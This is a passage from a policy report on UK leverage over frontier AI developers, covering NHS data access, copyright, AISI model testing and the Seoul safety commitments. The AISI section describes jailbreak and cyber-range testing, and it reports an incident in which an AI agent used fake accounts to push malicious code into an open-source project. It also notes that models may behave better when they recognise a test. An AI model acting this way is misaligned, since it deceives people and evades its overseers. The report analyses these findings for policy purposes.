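Nearly half of EY's £9.6 billion estimate is benefit to patients, such as better health, and the rest is savings for the NHS. Neither is income for an AI developer, so no developer would pay that much for the data. EY also did not subtract the cost of cleaning, linking and protecting the records, which it expected to be significant.

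EY separately estimated that the records might be worth "several billion pounds" to a buyer. It took what investors had paid for companies that held patient data and divided it by the number of records. At its typical figure of £100 per ordinary health record, 55 million records would come to £5.5 billion. But the investors were also buying software, staff and customers. One of EY's examples, IBM, spent about $4 billion on four health-data companies and sold most of that business in 2022, reportedly for about $1 billion. EY warned that the value depends on whether similar data is available elsewhere, and that extra records add less and less once a company has enough.

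Later figures mostly measure other things, such as the economic value of clinical trials. ABPI reports that trials contribute more than £7 billion a year to the British economy and bring the NHS over £1 billion in revenue. Better data could attract more trials, but most of that activity already happens without better data.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital

The best-known deal between the NHS and an AI developer gave the company a copy of the data. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share identifiable records of 1.6 million patients with Google's DeepMind. The company used them to build and test Streams, an app that warns doctors about sudden kidney injury. DeepMind said it did not train AI on the records.

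In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the hospital had broken the law, partly because it had told patients too little about a use they would not have expected. She did not fine the hospital or stop the app. She took no action against DeepMind, because the hospital was legally responsible for the data.

The hospital got Streams, an app that doctors liked, free for five years, and asked for nothing related to the safety of DeepMind's other work. In 2015 hardly anyone would have thought to ask. DeepMind had promised never to link the records to Google's products or accounts, and critics felt betrayed when Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the Streams team. Hospitals then had to decide whether to sign new contracts with Google. This gave them a second chance to set terms, but their doctors were already using the app.

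### Secure research environments

The NHS now prefers to keep the data and have users analyse it in a secure research environment. The custodian removes names and other direct identifiers, and approved users log in to analyse the records. Staff check the results, usually tables and charts, before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, one of the strictest systems, does not show researchers the records. They write their code using dummy data, and the system runs it on the real records.

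Giving a company this kind of access provides more durable leverage than handing over a copy. If the company breaks a safety term, the custodian can close its account the same day. Records also go out of date, so a company that wants current ones has to stay on good terms with the custodian. A government that has handed over a copy has to ask the company to delete it, and has no sure way of checking that it did.

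But the environment has to prevent copying. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on half a million volunteers, discovered in April 2026 that someone was offering participants' data for sale on a Chinese website. In one instance, a postgraduate had used a colleague's login to export the data, according to the oversight committee's report for UK Biobank (2026). The committee believes nobody bought any of the data. *The Adolescent Health Study*, by the patient privacy campaign group medConfidential, argues that UK Biobank had left a download function for the full dataset in a supposedly safe system.

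The ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, asks that companies be allowed to keep exporting some data to their own accredited environments, because medicines regulators may demand to see the records behind a result. That is a reasonable need, but each export weakens the government's ability to end access.

Trained models are harder to deal with than tables. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model as a container of data as well as a function, because researchers have extracted training data from ChatGPT. A company that takes a model out of the environment keeps what the model learned, and perhaps some patients' details, after its access ends. Engineers cannot remove one patient's record from a trained model, according to ZME Science, so a contract would have to require the company to delete the whole model. Outside the environment, checking that the company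 has deleted the model is as hard as checking that it has deleted a copy of the data.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) therefore wants only findings to leave, such as which patients benefit from a drug, and never the model. This would preserve the government's leverage. However, a frontier developer would have to bring its confidential model into an NHS system and leave the improved version there, so it could not use the improvement in its worldwide products. The rule that lets the government end access also removes most of what a general-purpose developer would want from the data.

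One compromise would be to let the developer train a small add-on to its model inside the environment and sell the result to NHS hospitals under a renewable licence. The government could refuse to renew the licence if the developer broke its terms. Most of the leverage would then come from the NHS's business, and refusing would be harder if hospitals relied on the product.

### The Foresight project

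In 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London were training a model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people in England to predict future illness and demand for care. Amazon's cloud business and the software company Databricks supported the computing. According to *UK AI 2025* (2025), a presentation by one of the researchers, industry partners could not see the records or the model, or influence the research questions, and the model had to stay inside NHS England's secure environment.

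The project had stricter technical safeguards than the Royal Free deal, but permission to use the data was disputed. GPs had supplied their patients' records for research on Covid-19. A joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that NHS England was using the records to train an AI model. NHS England then paused the project, within weeks of the universities announcing it in May 2025, as Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports. The pause was still in place in mid-2026, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

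medConfidential points out that the team had not asked to take any results out of the environment before the pause, and asks what its public claims of success were based on. That is a fair question for the researchers. But it also means that NHS England could stop the project without having to recover anything from anyone.

### Who can grant or refuse access

Each of the roughly 6,000 GP practices in England is the legal controller of its own patients' records. A technology minister who offered a developer the full NHS record would therefore be offering data that thousands of doctors control, and Foresight shows that their representatives can stop even a project run by the NHS.

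To centralise access, the government has set up the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), a company it owns, as a single point of entry for researchers across the United Kingdom. The UK government (2026) announced up to £600 million for it, from public funds and the medical charity Wellcome. The service launched in July 2026, according to BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026). However, NHS England's *Health Data Research Service* promised the first services only by the end of the year. A bill before Parliament would also create a single record for each patient. Ali, a trainee GP, fears in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026) that this will move control of records from doctors to politicians. Ministers would need a change like this to bargain with the data, but they could lose the cooperation of the doctors whom patients trust.

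The heads of the HDRS described their plans to a House of Lords committee in June, when the organisation had nine staff. The transcript, the Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), records that companies may train AI on the data only inside sealed environments, and that staff will audit all activity and review anything that leaves them. Charges must cover the full cost of the service, and the HDRS must follow the law on subsidies and public procurement. As of June, it had not decided whether to ask for a share of the intellectual property.

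These rules limit what the HDRS can lawfully ask for in exchange for access to its data. If it gave OpenAI a discount in return for early access to its next model, a rival could challenge the discount as an unlawful subsidy. The HDRS would also have to explain how early access related to health research. Conditions that protect patients would be easier to defend. For example, the HDRS could require prompt reports of leaks or medical errors, and strict security for the weights of any model trained on the records, since the weights may contain patient data. The security condition would be a safety commitment, but it would cover only models trained on the records.

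Patients can also withhold their data. By June 2026, 5.7% of patients in England had opted out of its use for research and planning, according to Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026). In 2021, more than 1.3 million people opted out in one month after press coverage of a plan to collect GP records centrally. Opt-outs rose by about 60,000 in four months of 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). The minister blamed mistrust of Palantir, the American company that leads the consortium running an NHS data platform. NHS England had just admitted that its paperwork did not disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable records (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*).

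In Understanding Patient Data's polling, 89% of people were comfortable with the use of their health data, but more than half of those said it depended on the situation. Only 35% supported NHS partnerships with technology companies, compared with 46% for universities. Nobody seems to have asked the public whether they would accept an American AI developer more readily if it had agreed to safety tests.

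Public mistrust makes a refusal credible, because ministers would lose few votes by turning a technology company away. Suppose access is worth 10 more to a general-purpose developer than its alternative, and granting it costs the government 5 in opt-outs and public anger. The government is then 5 better off without a deal, and the formula from Nash's solution gives a concession of:

*½ × (10 + 5) = 7.5*

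The government gets three-quarters of what the access is worth, whereas in the earlier example it had to pay the developer to take the building site. But a concession of 7.5 might be enough only for incident reports, not for a right to delay a release. The data gives the most leverage over companies that pose the least risk of the kind frontier safety terms address. If the records were worth 100 to a medical AI firm, it would concede 52.5, but its models are unlikely to help anyone attack a computer network.

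### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for approved purposes, including training and testing AI. Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and those for genetic data from 2031. Companies will apply to a national access body for a permit and work in a secure environment, from which they may take only anonymous results. People can opt out of having their data used in this way.

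This solves the problem of control better than the British system, because a hospital cannot simply refuse. But it leaves governments little to bargain with, because the access body must grant a permit if the application meets the regulation's criteria, and fees are tied to costs. A French minister could not withhold a permit until a developer agreed to have its models tested for cyberattack skills. The access body can consider risks to public security, though that probably means risks from the project itself.

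The regulation gives access bodies more power once a company has gained access. They can revoke the permit of a company that breaks the rules and bar it from access for up to five years. To use access to health data as leverage for AI safety, EU legislators could amend the regulation so that all 27 countries require applicants that train frontier models to comply with the AI Act's safety duties.

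### Copyright permission

A government can also offer developers the right to train on books, music and journalism without the owners' permission. British law already lets researchers copy works for non-commercial data analysis, but a company that copies works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence.

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let companies train AI on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out, and to make them more open about what they used. More than 11,500 people and organisations replied. Of those who filled in the online survey, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's plan. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence. The dispute was still unresolved when OpenAI paused Stargate UK three weeks later.

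Musicians, authors and publishers argue that an opt-out wrongly puts the burden on them rather than on developers. A novelist cannot tell which companies have copied her book, and an opt-out on her own website does nothing about copies elsewhere. They also say an exception would destroy an existing market, since OpenAI and others pay some newspapers for their articles. Developers reply that a model learns patterns from works and does not normally reproduce them, and that nobody could negotiate licences for billions of web pages. They warn that training will move to countries with looser rules, such as Japan.

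The developers are right that they can train elsewhere, and the courts have so far made this easier. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty got permission to appeal this point. While the ruling stands, a company can train in America and sell the model in Britain with little risk under British copyright law. The creators' case for licences is stronger than the developers admit, but a licensing requirement would have to cover every model sold in the country, wherever the company trained it.

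Copyright permission can serve as leverage because legislators can lawfully attach conditions to it. Parliament could limit a new copyright exception to developers that accept outside tests and report incidents, and EU legislators could do the same with the proposed GDPR article on AI training. But developers that can train abroad would concede little for the exception, and authors, not the government, would bear the cost. Repealing the exception later would not undo training already done. Developers would still need permission to use new articles and books, so news publishers would keep some bargaining power, but they would use it to negotiate payment.

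The British government owns a lot of material outright, including official statistics, maps and reports. It publishes much of this under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone in the world reuse it permanently, including for commercial purposes, so the government cannot add new conditions to what it has already released. It could still set terms for data that companies need updated daily, such as detailed weather observations, because it can stop supplying that data.

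## Government expertise in testing AI models

Frontier developers don't need NHS records, but they all need to know what a new model can do before criminals find out. Governments can help because they employ people who study how attackers work, and some of what those people know is secret. The best-known government tester is AISI, which Britain founded in 2023. Leading developers have let it examine models before release, although no law requires them to.

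### What AISI offers a developer

AISI says it has an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. The budget is large for a public testing body, though Anthropic took in about as much every twelve hours in the third quarter of 2026. AISI's leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

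A developer can hire good hackers and biologists itself, but it cannot easily get access to classified knowledge. To judge whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to compare the model's answers with findings from real weapons programmes, and governments keep those findings secret. A government chemist can warn the company that an answer is dangerous without explaining exactly why.

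AISI also sells no AI, so its opinion of a model's safeguards should carry more weight than the developer's own. But it needs the companies' goodwill to keep testing, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. It has still been fairly blunt. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

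In a capability test, AISI gives a model some tools and a goal, often with the safeguards switched off, and records how far it gets. In a safeguard test, its staff try to get forbidden answers out of a protected model. They look especially for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works on a whole class of forbidden requests. AISI depends on the developer most when it tests a model's capabilities without safeguards, because only the developer can switch them off, while anyone can attack the safeguards of a public product.

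### The Zero Energy test

AISI tests AI models' hacking ability on "ranges", which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

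AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

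*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

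AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second ability than for the first, since it is one simulated network. The models also faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The safeguards were off, so the test did not measure what a member of the public could do with either model.

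The range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected it to last much longer. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs would total about $2,000. Testing expertise therefore loses value quickly unless the government keeps paying for new tests. These tests may also become more expensive to run. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

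### Testing bodies in other countries

Ten other countries have set up organisations like AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Most are much smaller than AISI. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, which works out to about a twelfth of AISI's budget per year. Japan's institute had around 30 staff in late 2025, when the government said it wanted to double that number and eventually match AISI's size. South Korea placed its institute inside a public electronics research centre and planned for about 30 staff.

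The EU's AI Office has the legal power that AISI lacks, but too few testers. The Commission could address this shortage by appointing British testers as its independent experts. That would require an agreement on confidential data, and some member states might object to giving a foreign government's staff this role.

AISI already cooperates with several of these bodies. It signed agreements with Canada in 2024 and Australia in 2026, and issued a joint statement with Germany in June 2026. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect. Shared software makes it easier for a developer to accept one set of results in several countries. It also makes AISI easier to replace, because other testers can run the same tests.

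### How access grew between 2023 and 2026

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain "early or priority access" to models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies backed government testing before and after release. These promises were not binding and did not specify how early testers would get a model or how much access they would have to it.

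AISI said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. But Politico reported in April that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given AISI anything like early access. Companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what AISI would do with the results. They also did not want to repeat the tests for every government that asked, which is a reasonable worry now that there are eleven bodies like AISI.

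The British and American institutes published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024 and their second, of OpenAI's o1, that December. Both reports came out after the models were released. A year later AISI was testing an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether it would act against its users' intentions. In the spring of 2026 it tested Mythos Preview and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the two models as about equally capable at hacking.

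The arrangement broke down in September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official as explaining, "Because they're American companies". By then the two developers had launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the request reportedly covered (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

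Washington reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, from the first report of the request to the report of its reversal. The gap was 40 days counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. By 10 November, AISI was testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

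The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models. This concern has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws becomes more dangerous as more people get access to it. AISI's record gave Washington a further argument, though no official is reported to have used it. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* describes the most serious of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI disclosed in the summer, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. It knew of no real harm and has since tightened its security. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests, so the episode is not a strong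 reason to single out the British.

### Which allies got restricted models

Developers now release some models only to selected users. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, whose member organisations use it to find and fix software flaws, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. AISI received Mythos Preview as a tester. The European Commission also obtained access in June 2026. The fifteen partner countries that received Mythos shortly before Washington temporarily cut off access that month presumably wanted it to protect their own networks.

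CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI chose who received their newest models until July, when the administration began to dictate which organisations could have them. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. But when Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, it said it was coordinating with the government to admit foreign partners.

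A country's relations with Washington seem to explain this pattern better than its testing expertise does. If only eleven countries have a body like AISI, at least four of the fifteen got Mythos without one. AISI, the strongest tester among them, lost access to new models as soon as the White House objected.

### What developers changed after a test

The clearest cases come from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the British and American institutes. OpenAI said that the British institute, AISI, had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI responded by changing product settings, enforcing its policies differently and retraining the filters that detect dangerous requests. The American institute found a flaw that let an attacker take over a user's ChatGPT Agent session, and OpenAI fixed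 it within one business day.

Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful requests so that its filters missed them. The company redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking that one trick. Both companies' accounts are believable because they were admitting to embarrassing flaws, although they also had an interest in advertising their cooperation. There are probably more such fixes, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's pre-deployment tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

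AISI's effect on safeguards in general is harder to judge. Computer Weekly reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But developers had their own reasons to improve, and AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. It is also unclear why Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the malicious code incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, which could be better training or the models' ability to recognise tests. If the models recognise tests, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

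Other tests produced information but no visible change in a product. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos Preview when AISI published its results. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week with its own Critical rating. AISI's result confirmed a judgement that OpenAI had reached by itself. Before launching the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it had already stepped up the testing of its safeguards.

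Some test results affected the British government more than the developer. AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and the next day he warned a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control. He wants a G20 agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, which may prevent some attacks regardless of what OpenAI does.

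No AISI test is publicly known to have made a developer cancel a release or delay it by more than the time the test took. The known fixes are also ones a sensible company would want to make once it learned of the flaw.

### Influence without legal power

AISI cannot demand a model or stop a release, so its effect on developers is mostly persuasion. It could threaten to stop testing, but the threat would not be credible, because testing is the very thing the government wants. Suppose a British test is worth 4 more to a developer than the best alternative, and the government would be 10 worse off without it. The formula from Nash's solution gives a concession of:

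*½ × (4 − 10) = −3*

In practice, the British government pays the developer in kind, because taxpayers fund the testers and the developer gets the findings.

Defenders of the voluntary system reply that a respected tester is hard to refuse. Once a company has let AISI test its last five models, journalists, customers and legislators will ask why it held back the sixth. The refusals of September 2026 attracted bad publicity, but both developers launched their models anyway, and they avoided most of the embarrassment by pointing to Washington's request. Access returned because the White House changed its mind. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a developer that refused on its own initiative, though it does suggest that bad publicity in Britain cannot outweigh a request from the American government.

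Even where withholding a model from government testers hurts a developer, ministers do not control the harm, because it comes from the press and customers. They could increase it cheaply by having AISI publish a register of every major model, showing when its testers got the model, how long they had and whether the developer switched off the safeguards for them. Hospitals and banks could then see which products had gone untested, and public bodies could refuse to buy those.

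A legal duty would be firmer, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it would need new legislation. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government announced plans in October 2026 to adjust the law on AI security threats. If Parliament required any company selling a frontier model in Britain to give AISI access first, a developer would lose a few days of work and have little reason to leave the market. But if Washington again told American companies to keep AISI out, they would obey and postpone the British launch, and British users would have to wait for the model.

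### American and private evaluators

AISI's closest substitute is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It has access to American classified knowledge, including that of the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the US government can put far more pressure on the companies. The two bodies often work together, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But for an American developer that has already been through the American tests, a British test adds less than it would have in 2023.

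Private firms can replace much of the cyber testing too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by Irregular, a security company, of one of the models that AISI ran on Zero Energy. Irregular's test was more realistic than AISI's simulated network in that it involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest, "elite" ones. Private firms are weaker on chemical and biological weapons, where the relevant knowledge is secret.

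In autumn 2026 developers went further and let private evaluators work inside their companies. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

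These agreements reduce AISI's bargaining power, because a developer that turns it away can now point to other outsiders who know the company better. But they probably improve safety, because an evaluator inside the company can examine models the company never intends to sell, which neither a market regulator nor a pre-release test would cover. The access still depends on the company's consent, and a non-profit that finds something alarming has no police, courts or intelligence agencies behind it.

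The agreements also give AISI a precedent. A developer can no longer easily argue that outsiders in its offices would endanger its secrets, or that it must be able to veto what they publish. AISI could ask for the same terms for a few of its own staff. It could start with Google DeepMind in London, which expanded its research agreement with AISI in December 2025, though the White House might object there too. More modestly, AISI could ask for copies of the security incident reports that American developers must now make to their own government under a rule that President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October.

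## Summits and the value of government endorsement

A developer that lets AISI test its models can tell customers and investors that a government has examined them. This adds to its legitimacy, the public standing a company gains when governments treat it as a responsible partner and loses when a government censures it. Ministers confer legitimacy through summit invitations and joint announcements, and can usually withhold it without a new law.

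### What legitimacy is worth to a developer

Companies that sell to regulated industries probably need legitimacy most. A bank may have to show its supervisor why it trusts an AI supplier, which is easier if the supplier works with governments. When sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the security firm NCC Group expected signing to help the companies keep their customers' confidence. A company preparing to sell shares also has to tell investors about serious risks, which can include disputes with governments. Anthropic has filed its prospectus and OpenAI may list in 2027, so both have a reason to avoid such disputes.

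Censure could cost a company more than a fine. If criticism from governments led customers to spend 1% less with Anthropic, the company would lose $170 million a quarter at its latest revenue, more than the maximum AI Act fine it could face in 2026. The 1% is hypothetical, and there is little evidence on how customers react to such criticism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

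Governments face fewer legal obstacles to withholding endorsement than to acting on competition or data protection, because a minister can decline to share a stage with a company for almost any reason. But the damage to the company depends on how customers and the press react, as it does when a company shuts out AISI. A summit also looks like a failure if OpenAI and Google stay away, so the host may want their signatures more than they want an invitation.

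### The Seoul commitments clause by clause

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight clauses:

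- *Clause I.* Companies assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- *Clause II.* They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and check how close each model comes.
- *Clause III.* They explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, including how they will protect the weights of unreleased models.
- *Clause IV.* They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. If they cannot bring the risk back below it, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
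- *Clauses V and VI.* They keep improving these methods, and assign staff and resources to them.
- *Clause VII.* They publish how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They share further details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.
- *Clause VIII.* They explain what part outsiders, including governments, play in assessing their models.

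Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy covering these points, before the next summit in Paris.

On paper, clause IV comes close to the two most demanding safety terms, a delayed release and a halt to training, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has reached it. Companies may also change their approach later if they publicly explain why.

Under the commitments, which Britain and South Korea negotiated, companies should consider evaluations by their home governments and by other bodies those governments consider appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for most signatories is the United States. The text therefore gave the American government a larger role than Britain's or South Korea's. It also gave Washington a say over foreign testers more than two years before Washington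 asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

### What the hosts gave in return

The two governments mainly offered publicity. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes praise from ministers alongside statements from company executives, and notes that the commitments build on earlier ones made at Bletchley and to the White House. Signing was easy for the leading developers. OpenAI compared the commitments to a framework it had adopted the year before, and Anthropic had published its own framework in September 2023.

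When the hosts gave this praise, most of the leading developers had not yet given AISI the early access they had promised. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The government could instead have required developers to provide the promised access before adding them to the list.

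### How many companies kept their promise

The frameworks were due by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which draws on the same tracker, counts four of these as partly compliant and six as falling short.

More companies joined, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve with a published framework and six without one, while IBM and Samsung have published documents that cover only part of what they promised. Mistral missed a deadline set for a summit in Paris, where the company is based. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging it to publish a full framework. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities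 grow* (2026), Mistral's defence is that its models are open-weight, so businesses can add the controls they need. That does not address clause IV, which is about whether to release a model at all, and nobody can recall open weights after release.

Still, the deadline had some effect. In March 2025, METR examined nine policies published since its previous survey (METR, 2025), and several of the companies that wrote them would probably not have done so without the deadline.

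The policies are weak. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. These criteria are demanding for a young industry, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have written much stronger policies.

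Companies scored lowest on the promises that matter most. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used words such as "may consider" about pausing development. If a policy defines a threshold only as "severe" risk, outsiders cannot tell when a model has reached it, so it is never clear that the promise in clause IV has taken effect. Some policies also weakened. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give them information.

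### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within days offered it to all its free users. According to TIME, 22 days after the release the company published a short model card, a document on how it had built and tested the model. A 17-page version followed on 28 April. In it, Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them or say whether AISI was among them.

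In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had earlier said the release was "experimental" and that it had already run safety tests. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI, but only after the release.

The commitments set no date for publishing test results, so Google's delay went against their spirit more than their wording. PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the letter, has a stronger case on clause VIII, because Google did not say whether governments had taken part in testing even when reporters asked. Google answered under public pressure, five months after the release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes similar gaps at Meta and OpenAI. PauseAI's British branch said it had focused on Google because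 DeepMind is in London, so a company's location may affect how much criticism it gets.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company removed this commitment on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports.

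Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, as the Seoul text requires. But the pause was the company's way of carrying out clause IV, which it had signed with no exception for competition. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

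The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Its reviewers include prominent advocates of stricter AI rules, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new policies. These companies evidently did not value a good reputation enough to promise to stop while their rivals continued.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

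Safety dominated the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, but its main result was safety commitments from AI companies. Governments there also planned to develop proposals on severe risks before the next summit, according to the UK government.

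Investment became the main focus of the Paris summit in February 2025, where France promoted private investment in its data centres. Sixty-one countries signed a declaration endorsing inclusive AI, but Britain and the United States declined.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 went further in this direction. Fortune (2026) describes it as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". According to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 88 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States. That is more than three times as many as at Bletchley. Brookings (2026) notes that the agenda had shifted from safety towards spreading the use of AI. Companies made new voluntary commitments. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, the first was to gather evidence on how people use AI,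 which could help policymakers but does not limit what a developer may release.

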